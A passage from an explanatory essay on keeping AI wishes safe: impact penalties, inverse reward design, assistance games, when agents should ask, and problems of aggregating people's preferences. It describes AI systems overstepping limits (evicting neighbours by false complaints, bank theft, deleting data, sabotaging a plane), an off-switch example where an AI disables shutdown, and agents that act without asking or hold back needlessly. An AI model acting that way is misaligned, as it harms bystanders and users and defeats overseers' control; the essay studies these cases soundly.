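(1 − p) × (expected reward now) + p × (expected ability to pursue the true goal from here),

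with both expectations taken over the goals the designer might have in mind. So the penalties keep mistakes correctable. The paper also warns that an AI that protects its own abilities may stop people from correcting it.

### Experiments in small worlds

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on simple grids. Besides the sushi restaurant, they used a room with a vase on the shortest path, a room where the AI could push a box aside or jam it into a corner, and a puzzle where two boxes stood between the AI and two coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

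| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box jammed | Boxes jammed in the coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the AI for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task itself required something irreversible. Coins disappear when the AI collects them, so it lost that reward anyway and had no reason to avoid irreversible changes to the boxes.

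These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory when the puzzle grew to three coins and three boxes. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle the larger puzzle, but the agent using it still jammed about one box per run, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test, set on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. One careless move can start a chain of changes across the board. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green cells, which are easy to destroy. To measure side effects, the researchers run a copy of the world without the agent and compare where the green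 cells end up. They keep this score out of training because an agent could otherwise simply learn to protect green cells.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which they did not choose by hand. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. Raising that number became the auxiliary goal. The agent practised this for a million steps, then trained on the real task for another 3.9 million, with a penalty whenever an action changed how well it could raise the number.

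| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns in a still world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues think that wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But the benefit varied widely between tasks, and the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, prevented more side effects in two of the still worlds. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty moved erratically and usually got no reward.

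Too heavy a penalty keeps the agent from doing its task. In SafeLife, agents with a high penalty weight λ stopped moving. In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore scored 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished.

### The neighbours and the bank

Impact penalties work well against the sleepless man's most destructive option, making the house next door unliveable, because it would put a great many states out of reach, including every state in which someone lives there. Eviction is harder to detect because the house still stands, new tenants move in, and the AI can do nearly everything it could do before. The table assigns invented amounts of measured change to the man's five plans and deducts one quiet night for each unit.

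| Plan | Quiet nights | Measured change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earplugs | 200 | 1 | 199 |
| Soundproofing | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| Agreement with the neighbours | 330 | 5 | 325 |
| Eviction on false complaints | 360 | 6 | 354 |
| Making their house unliveable | 365 | 500 | −135 |

The penalty stops the AI from wrecking the house, but the AI still evicts the family. A bigger penalty hardly helps, because the AI chooses the agreement only if the penalty is between 30 and 32.5 nights per unit. Above that range, the AI buys earplugs. Below it, the AI evicts the family, or wrecks the house if the penalty is very close to zero.

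The AI loses much the same reachable states whether this family is evicted or moves away happily to be near a grandmother. In both cases it can no longer reach the states in which the family lives next door, so a designer who raised the penalty for eviction on those grounds would raise it for the happy move by a similar amount.

The bank theft can receive an even smaller penalty. If the AI could send the money back, the theft puts no state permanently out of reach, so a version of relative reachability that ignores delays gives it no penalty. A version that shrinks R by 1% per step gives it at most 1% of the maximum penalty if the AI could restore everything in one step. The customers have still lost their savings, because the AI does not intend to return them.

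Attainable utility preservation looks more promising here because it penalises gains in what an AI can attain, and a million pounds would help with many goals. But it would penalise the woman's honest business for the same gain. It can also penalise an AI too little for seizing power that it could seize at any moment. Turner and colleagues show this with an off-switch that an AI must disable within two steps to stay running. The auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the AI stays on, with later points discounted by 0.4% per step. Disabling the switch at the first step gives the AI 250 points, and waiting a step before disabling it gives 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between running and being off is 250. An AI that can break into the bank tonight can probably do it tomorrow, so stealing the money now adds little to what it could already attain.

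The methods would have been more useful in the gym and PocketOS incidents, because neither agent could undo what it had done. But a penalty would have helped only if the agent had predicted that it couldn't undo the action, and the PocketOS agent had guessed wrongly about what it was deleting.

### Counting what other people can still do

The trouble with eviction and theft is that these penalties track the AI's own abilities, and the victims are other people. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose prospects count. Their AI receives its ordinary reward, r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes, it also receives

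γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

Here s′ is the state in which the AI leaves the world, V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do from there, and P(V) is the probability that V describes such a person correctly. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the AI ignores everyone else.

In one experiment, an AI and another agent each have to build a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. The other agent follows a fixed routine, while the AI learns how to behave.

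| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The AI loses one point by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Even this small amount of consideration for the other agent removes most of the harm. Letting the other agent go first only moves eight points from the AI to the other agent.

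This approach distinguishes eviction from a welcome move, because eviction worsens the family's prospects while a welcome move improves them. It also penalises the bank theft even if the AI could reverse it, because the customers can no longer spend their savings. But a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty, just as it can outweigh a fine for robbery. If honest work brings in £50,000, the robbery brings in £1,000,000 and α₁ is 1, the AI robs the bank unless α₂ is above 0.95.

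A designer also has to decide how to combine different people's prospects. In another example from the paper, an AI plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for several others. If the AI maximises their average prospects, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it prioritises whoever is worst off, it leaves the doll closer to the farthest person. The researchers also tried replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the AI is penalised for making people worse off but not rewarded for making them better off. That AI leaves the doll where it found it. Under the averaging version, an AI could rob one customer and offset this by helping others. The version that counts only losses prevents this, but an AI could still hurt someone and then help them just enough to return them to where they started.

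An AI that gives a lot of weight to one person's interests can harm someone else. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells an example with a garden on the shortest path to an exit. Its owner, Alice, loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. If the AI gives Alice a weight of 0, it tramples the flowers, and if it gives her a weight of 1, it walks round them. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third person, Bob, to take the long way too.

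The method requires information about what other people value, and the 2021 paper leaves open how an AI would learn this and how it should compare people whose gains and losses come on different scales. If a million customers lose a pound each and hardly notice, an AI that measures their loss by how upset they are might count the total as almost nothing. The agents in these experiments acted on small grids, alongside a few others whose rewards the researchers had written themselves.

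### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list every state that an agent with a web browser might reach. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing the Qᵢ with scores from other AI models. Each of these overseers rates the proposed action a and a cautious alternative a₀, and the penalty is the total disagreement between the two sets of ratings:

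Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own rating. After each action, λ rises if the action did harm and falls if it didn't, much like a penalty weight in constrained training. This steers the long-run rate of harm towards the designer's target.

They tried this on a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games with labels for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, watched for things like harm and dishonesty. Without a penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and the player earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the points to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the points to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the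 safest action.

The overseers in this experiment rated specific kinds of wrong, so the penalty applies to those rather than to change in general. This suits the bank theft better, because an honesty overseer would presumably rate a break-in very differently from an invoice. But the method controls an average, so one enormous theft could fit inside a 5% allowance. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs someone to detect each harm after it happens.

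In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) give each tool in their simulated office and shop a label that shows whether it only reads something, makes a change the agent can correct later, or does something the agent can't take back. The last group includes deleting data, sending email and moving money. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient has read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The agent must propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.

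Asking the user to confirm irreversible actions handles the transfer that relative reachability would miss, since all payments count as irreversible, however few numbers they change. But a woman who didn't mind robbing the bank could approve the theft, because the user is the one who confirms. Training small models on examples of good behaviour greatly improved their success on familiar office tasks, although asking first carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Adding training that specifically discouraged bad actions brought no further improvement.

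### Wishes that need large changes

Many good wishes require a great deal of change. A cure for cancer would alter millions of lives, and an AI penalised for every change might prefer to do nothing. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues answered a small version of this objection with the example of making an omelette. An absolute ban on irreversible changes would forbid breaking the eggs. With a penalty instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

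A general penalty on side effects prevents a harmful shortcut only when the shortcut gains little. The penalty is also about the same whether the AI makes an omelette with your eggs or a neighbour's, because both change the world by about the same amount.

The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the AI does something useful. As the penalty falls, the first plan to score better than doing nothing is the one with the most reward per unit of measured change. The robbery brings in twenty times as much as a year of honest work, so it comes first unless it causes more than twenty times as much measured change. It might even cause less, since a break-in might alter a few accounts overnight, while a year of honest work involves thousands of emails, orders and payments.

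Measures that penalise gains as well as losses are especially hard on ambitious wishes, as Krakovna and colleagues concede. *Be Considerate* would let an AI cure people without penalty, because the patients' prospects improve. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already described side effects as a stand-in for harm to others and written that if everyone likes a side effect, "there's no need to avoid it". But whether an AI may treat a patient who has refused the cure also depends on consent.

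## Uncertainty about the wish, and asking before acting

Rules and impact penalties supplement a wish, but the AI still interprets the wish literally. Another approach builds on Stuart Russell's suggestion that a request is only evidence of what a person wants. An AI that is unsure what the wisher wants has a reason to avoid drastic plans, and sometimes to ask before acting.

### Inverse reward design

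Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths, so she gives it points for arriving quickly and deducts some for crossing grass. Then the robot comes to lava. Alice never gave lava a score, so a robot that takes her points literally may drive straight in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show how a robot could infer what Alice wanted from the points.

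Let φ(ξ) list the features of a route ξ, such as how much grass it crosses, and let w list the weight on each feature, so that the route scores w·φ(ξ). Alice wrote the weights w̃, but her true preferences are w\*. The method assumes that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the places they had in mind. If M is the map on which Alice tested the robot, then

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]),

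where E is the average over the routes that the robot would take on M if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) · P(w\*).

Since M has no lava, Alice would have written the same weights whether she dreads lava or doesn't mind it. The robot can therefore learn a lot from the weights about how she values grass, but nothing about how she values lava. It then draws a sample of weights that Alice might have meant, finds each route's lowest score under any of them, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. Some of the sampled weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes around the lava.

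In simulated grids, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each kind of terrain. It also did better than the literal robot when neither had a lava sensor. Both struggled when a classifier had first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same is true of the sleepless man's wish. When he said "gone", he was probably picturing a removal van, and he would have used the same word whether or not he minded false complaints. Suppose his AI thinks he may not care about the family at all, or may count their eviction as a loss of 400 quiet nights. In the worst case, eviction scores 360 − 400 = −40 and an agreement with the family scores 320, so the AI seeks an agreement. But if the AI is uncertain only about how much he values sleep, and doesn't consider that he might care about the family, it evicts them.

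Planning for the worst also makes the AI avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected follow-up questions to be the key to fixing this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added such questions. Its AI asks the designer to compare possible sets of points, and it chooses the most informative questions to ask.

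A designer can also be wrong about what a robot's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, one leading to safety and the other to danger. If the robot's supervisor mixes up the switches, every way of awarding points that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot into danger. Working out the "true" points doesn't help, because the supervisor is mistaken about what the switches do.

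The robot works out which places the supervisor might want it to avoid, and asks about a place only when it can't find a plan without asking. On grids of 121 squares with obstacles, it asked about 12 questions on average and broke none of the supervisor's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, broke six. The supervisor was simulated and always answered correctly, whereas real people sometimes make mistakes.

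### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the relationship between a person and a robot as a two-player game. The person knows what they want, while the robot has only a range of guesses. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how well the result satisfies the person's preferences. Researchers now call this an assistance game. If the person wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when the person gets it, not for having coffee itself, so it benefits from finding out how they like it.

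The robot has a reason to ask questions without being programmed to, because a question that leads to a better result raises the robot's own reward. The person also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to them, and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that the person strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but a robot that infers they value the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

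Such games are hard to solve, which is one reason they have had little influence on real products. *AssistanceZero* (2025) solves a fairly complex one, in which an AI helps a person build something in a Minecraft-like world without being told what the person is building. The paper also argues that the usual way of training assistants, which rewards single answers that people rate highly, discourages them from asking questions.

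### Evidence in an unbroken vase

An AI can learn something about a person's wishes before it asks. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually lived in a place for some time before a robot arrives. If Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is still whole, she has probably taken care not to break it.

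Suppose there is a 90% chance that a careless person would have broken the vase by now, and a 5% chance that a careful person would have. If the robot starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be either, seeing the vase intact raises the chance that she is careful from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The algorithm does this on a larger scale. For each set of preferences Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that could have led to the present scene, then looks for the preferences that make the scene most likely.

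This method can sometimes distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, which impact penalties can't easily do. In one test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. Robots with impact penalties treated using up a battery as a side effect, so they let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention keeping it running. A robot using the new method observed that one battery was gone and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and put in the other battery.

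The tests were small, and the robot had an exact model of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea to robots with simulated bodies, and these robots learned a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

The method fails when the person never had a chance to do the damage. If the robot knew that Alice's route had never passed near a vase, it learned nothing from the vase's survival and broke it. Similarly, the woman who wants a million pounds has never robbed a bank, but she doesn't know how to, so her clean record is little evidence of whether she would mind a robbery. The sleepless man could have forged complaints at any time in the past ten years, so the fact that he hasn't is better evidence that he would object, although he may never have thought of it.

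The bank's passwords are more informative because they show that someone made an effort to keep outsiders away from the money. But they are evidence of what the bank wants, and an AI that serves only the woman would treat them as an obstacle.

### The sum for asking

Suppose the woman's AI is about to sign a contract for her business. It thinks there is a 2% chance that the contract breaks some condition she hasn't mentioned, in which case she would lose £5,000. Interrupting her costs £1 of her time. If p is the chance of a problem, L the loss and c the cost of the interruption, the AI should ask when

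p × L > c.

Here p × L is £100, so the question is well worth £1. It would be worth asking even if the chance of a problem were only one in 4,000.

This calculation assumes that she reads the question, spots the problem and answers correctly. If she would catch only half of these problems, the question is worth £50. The calculation also assumes that her answer prevents the whole loss, and that turning down the contract costs her nothing. A bigger problem is that the AI has to estimate the chance of breaking a condition that nobody has told it about. If it puts the chance at one in 10,000, it expects to lose 50p and doesn't ask.

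Asking is also less valuable when mistakes are easy to reverse. If she could cancel the contract for £20, the 2% risk would cost 40p on average, and the AI should sign it and let her correct any mistake. But this only works if she is likely to notice the mistake in time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does a more elaborate version of this calculation. It lists what the user might mean, simulates their answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better those answers would let it act. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. On a set of household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also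 did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often concluded that it didn't need to ask. A language model played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

### Losses that fall on the neighbours

The sum can go wrong when the loss falls on somebody else. Suppose the sleepless man's AI wants to write to his neighbours' landlord, and there is a 2% chance that the letter gets the family evicted, which would cost them £5,000. The man would lose nothing, so if the AI counts only his losses, p × L is zero and it sends the letter without asking him. The AI should count any guilt he would feel, but at a 2% risk, guilt alone justifies asking a question that costs £1 only if it is as bad for him as losing more than £50.

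Assistance games have the same gap, because the robot's reward is the reward of the one person it serves. The family matters only as much as the man cares about them. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned extending the game to groups of people with competing aims, but didn't do so in that paper. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count only the user's rewards and costs.

A designer could add the family's £5,000 to L. The AI would then have a reason to ask the man, but he can't consent for the family, and his answer may not protect them. The problem is worse in the bank theft. If the AI is sure that the woman would approve, asking her can't change its plan, so it has no reason to ask, however much the customers could lose.

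### Agents ask less when they act

If a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", an agent can reasonably move an old thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. The agent has more reason to ask before deleting the file permanently. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios like this to test whether models check with the user when they should. In 48 pairs, the scenarios were designed to differ in only one feature: whether the user had requested the action, how much was at stake, whether the action was reversible, or who would see the result.

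Ten models read each scenario five times and chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students had labelled the same scenarios. The table compares the choices of some of the models with the students' majority label.

| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
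| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so some of these "mistakes" are matters of opinion. Agreement with the students is also a weak sign of good judgement. A crude rule that checked for risky words agreed with them more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how misleading a high score can be.

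Each model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the action. Making an action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. This is a discouraging sign for bystanders, although an action can be visible to others without harming them.

These were only judgements about an action that somebody else proposed. When the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools, all of them asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements on these tasks, but ended only 4.2% of its attempts by asking the user a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the models asked less. But the result is consistent with SABench, where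 agents often acted on ambiguous requests despite an instruction to ask first.

The models did much better with explicit rules. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three of them chose correctly at least 97% of the time. So a designer who knows that permanent deletion needs approval can write that rule down and expect the agent to follow it nearly always, at least in short tests. Calculating whether to ask matters most in situations the written rules don't cover.

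### Users who approve too much

Asking protects users only if they say no when they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

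One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided when to ask | Questions per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
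|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent always asked | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

All three groups felt highly in control, but people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the agent asked about, and some approved kinds of actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

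The gap between the rule-writers and the people who approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rule-writers and the AI model's group did not. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the first 94 participants showed the same pattern.

The study didn't measure whether the rule-writers read the questions before clicking "yes", and its timings don't clearly suggest that they clicked without reading. They spent about nine seconds on each question, slightly longer than the people who had to approve everything, and they faced fewer questions. Part of the difference between the groups arises because anyone who firmly opposed an action could block it with "never" and so wasn't asked about it. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since plenty of travellers would like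 a lounge pass and nobody in the study was spending real money.

The value of asking depends less on why the woman approves bad contracts than on how often she does. If she approves two-thirds of the contracts she ought to refuse, a question that seemed worth £100 is worth about £33. That is still far more than £1, but asking leaves most of the risk in place.

### Too many questions

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled their work, and found 6,623. In 276 (4.2%), the agent had taken a consequential action without asking, and in 81 (1.2%) it had asked needlessly. Another 498 were about agents doing work outside the task.

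People complained about missing questions more than three times as often as about needless ones. But people are probably more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary pop-up, and Mittal and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each problem is. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The users considered acting without asking more serious and harder to notice. Both sources rely on people who use agents, so they are unlikely to include harm to others, such as a family evicted by somebody else's agent.

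One needless question may be trivial, but many of them can make the important ones less useful. Suppose the woman's AI asks her one question a day, about the contract with £100 at risk, and she would spot the problem 90% of the time, so the question is worth £90. Now suppose the AI adds 49 questions about things that don't matter, and she gets so used to approving them that she would spot the contract problem only 10% of the time. The important question is now worth £10, and the 50 questions together cost her £50, so she would be better off if the AI never asked her anything.

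An AI should save its questions for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo. Yan suggests that an agent could propose narrower rules based on what the user has already approved, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

The wording of a question also matters. Most men kept awake by noise would say yes to "Shall I contact the landlord about the noise?", but far fewer would say yes to "Shall I send the landlord 40 complaints under false names, so that he evicts the family?" In *DelegationBench*, when a model asked a simple permission question and received a plain yes, it went ahead 97.5% of the time. An agent that has asked only the first question could treat the man's yes as permission to send the false complaints.

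## Rights, consent and wishes that conflict

No matter how carefully the sleepless man answers his AI's questions, he answers only for himself, so the family next door may still lose their home. The AI could serve the family's wishes as well, but their wishes conflict with his, so it would need some way of deciding between them.

### An AI that serves one person

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a robot, Robbie, that cares only about what its owner, Harriet, wants. When Harriet discovers that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, Robbie has already arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie has no reason to avoid harming them, and Russell suggests that it might also take money from online bank accounts for her.

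Making Harriet legally liable for everything Robbie does wouldn't help, because Robbie would make its thefts undetectable. Even if rules somehow prevented outright crimes, Robbie would still push into the supermarket queue and, on the way home, walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Dung (2023) makes a similar point about developers in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*. An AI perfectly faithful to malicious designers could be extremely harmful, so making an AI faithful doesn't settle whose values it should serve.

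In his book review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. He expects no more cheating from smart robot servants than from smart human ones. This is plausible for a bank, which can afford good defences, but less reassuring for a family with no AI or for the stranger on the gym's waiting list, whose place nobody was guarding.

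### Adding up everyone's wishes

Russell's alternative is an AI that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences and chooses the plan with the highest total. This is a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall.

Suppose ten residents of a street would each gain 1 unit of well-being if a noisy neighbour left, and he would lose 6. The total is 10 − 6 = 4, so an AI that maximises total well-being removes him. It counts his loss in full, but whether he can stay depends on how many residents would gain. Counting his loss twice would let him stay, since 10 − 12 = −2, but the AI would still remove him if three more residents each gained 1 unit, since 13 − 12 = 1.

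Some people would accept this result. The economist John Harsanyi gave two well-known arguments for adding up gains and losses, which Weymark (2013) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C*. In one, you choose for the street as if you had an equal chance of being any of the people on it. You would have ten chances in 11 of gaining 1 and one chance in 11 of losing 6, which is an average gain of 4/11, so you would choose removal if you cared only about the average.

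Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem. It assumes that individual and social preferences both follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Social preferences must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Russell notes that the theorem also requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about the facts. Amartya Sen, another economist, raised a deeper objection in 1976. The utilities in the theorem represent how people choose between gambles, and Sen argued that they don't measure welfare the way a utilitarian needs. If he is right, the theorem doesn't show that we should add up how much eviction hurts the neighbour and how much it helps the residents.

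It is also hard to know whether the neighbour's 6 and the residents' 1s are on the same scale. Russell thinks people's scales probably don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them from observation. But the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", who feels pleasure and pain far more intensely than anyone else. If the noisy neighbour were one, the AI would let him drum all night.

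An impartial AI would also be hard to sell. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry, and Robbie says it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Russell concludes that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson replies that giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal for her. Suppose a pound is worth the same to everyone. Moving a million pounds from a bank's customers to the woman who wished for it would then produce no net benefit if everyone counted equally, but a net benefit of £10,000 if her gains counted for just 1% more.

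A reader of Russell's *Human Compatible* suggested resolving this by treating making people worse off differently from failing to help them. The AI could then favour its owner when it decides whom to help, but not when it decides whom to harm. Most employers expect something similar of a good assistant. The distinction requires the AI to know what already belongs to whom, which it can't learn from a sum of preferences.

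### Leaving out spite

Harsanyi refused to count preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", because no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, explains that utilitarians need some such exclusion because, if only the amount of satisfaction matters, they can't distinguish between feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism.

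If the ten residents want the neighbour gone because they enjoy seeing him suffer, the exclusion removes their gains, so the total becomes −6 and he stays. But if they only want to sleep, their gains still count and he has to go. Residents who dislike him for his religion would also have a reason to tell the AI that the problem was the noise.

Even an AI that could read people's motives would have trouble separating the good from the bad. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Envy is usually milder and mixed with affection. Russell points out that someone who cares a lot about a friend but also envies them can look just like someone who cares a little and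 feels no envy. He also worries that some pride may be essential to self-esteem. In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) observes that almost everyone has at least some suspect attitudes, so excluding them would affect nearly everybody.

BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. He would ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. If nine friends want Ann to have the last place in a gym class, a simple sum counts her interest ten times and a stranger's once. But hoping that a sick friend recovers is also an external preference, so this rule excludes kind wishes as well as spiteful ones. It also doesn't help the noisy neighbour, because the residents' wish to sleep is personal.

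### Two neighbours and a concert ticket

Many wishes about other people are merely meddlesome. In 1970 Sen proved the liberal paradox, which shows that no method of combining preferences can always respect both the preferences that everyone shares and each person's control over their own life.

Suppose an AI serves two neighbours, Albert and Ben, and has one free ticket to a heavy metal concert. Albert thinks the music is corrupting and would prefer that nobody went, but he would rather sit through it himself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would love to go, but would be even happier if Albert went and loosened up a little.

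| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | Nobody goes | Albert goes | Ben goes |
| Ben | Albert goes | Ben goes | Nobody goes |

Each of the AI's three options is wrong by some standard. It shouldn't send Albert, because whether he goes or the ticket is wasted is up to him, and he would waste it. It shouldn't waste the ticket, because whether Ben goes or the ticket is wasted is up to Ben, and he would go. And it shouldn't send Ben, because both men would rather Albert went.

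Sen proved that no method for making group choices can satisfy three conditions, each of which looks mild. The method must work for any preferences people might have. If everybody prefers one option to another, the method must rank that option higher. And at least two people must each have a pair of options that they alone decide between.

One response is to ignore what each man wants for the other, as Dworkin's rule would. Albert stays at home and Ben goes, although both would have preferred the reverse. Another is to let them agree that Albert will go and Ben will stay at home. But on the night, Albert would still rather skip the concert, and Ben would have grounds to complain only if Albert had promised to go. An AI that knows both men's preferences can tell that the deal would suit them, but neither has promised anything yet.

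### Nozick's case for side constraints

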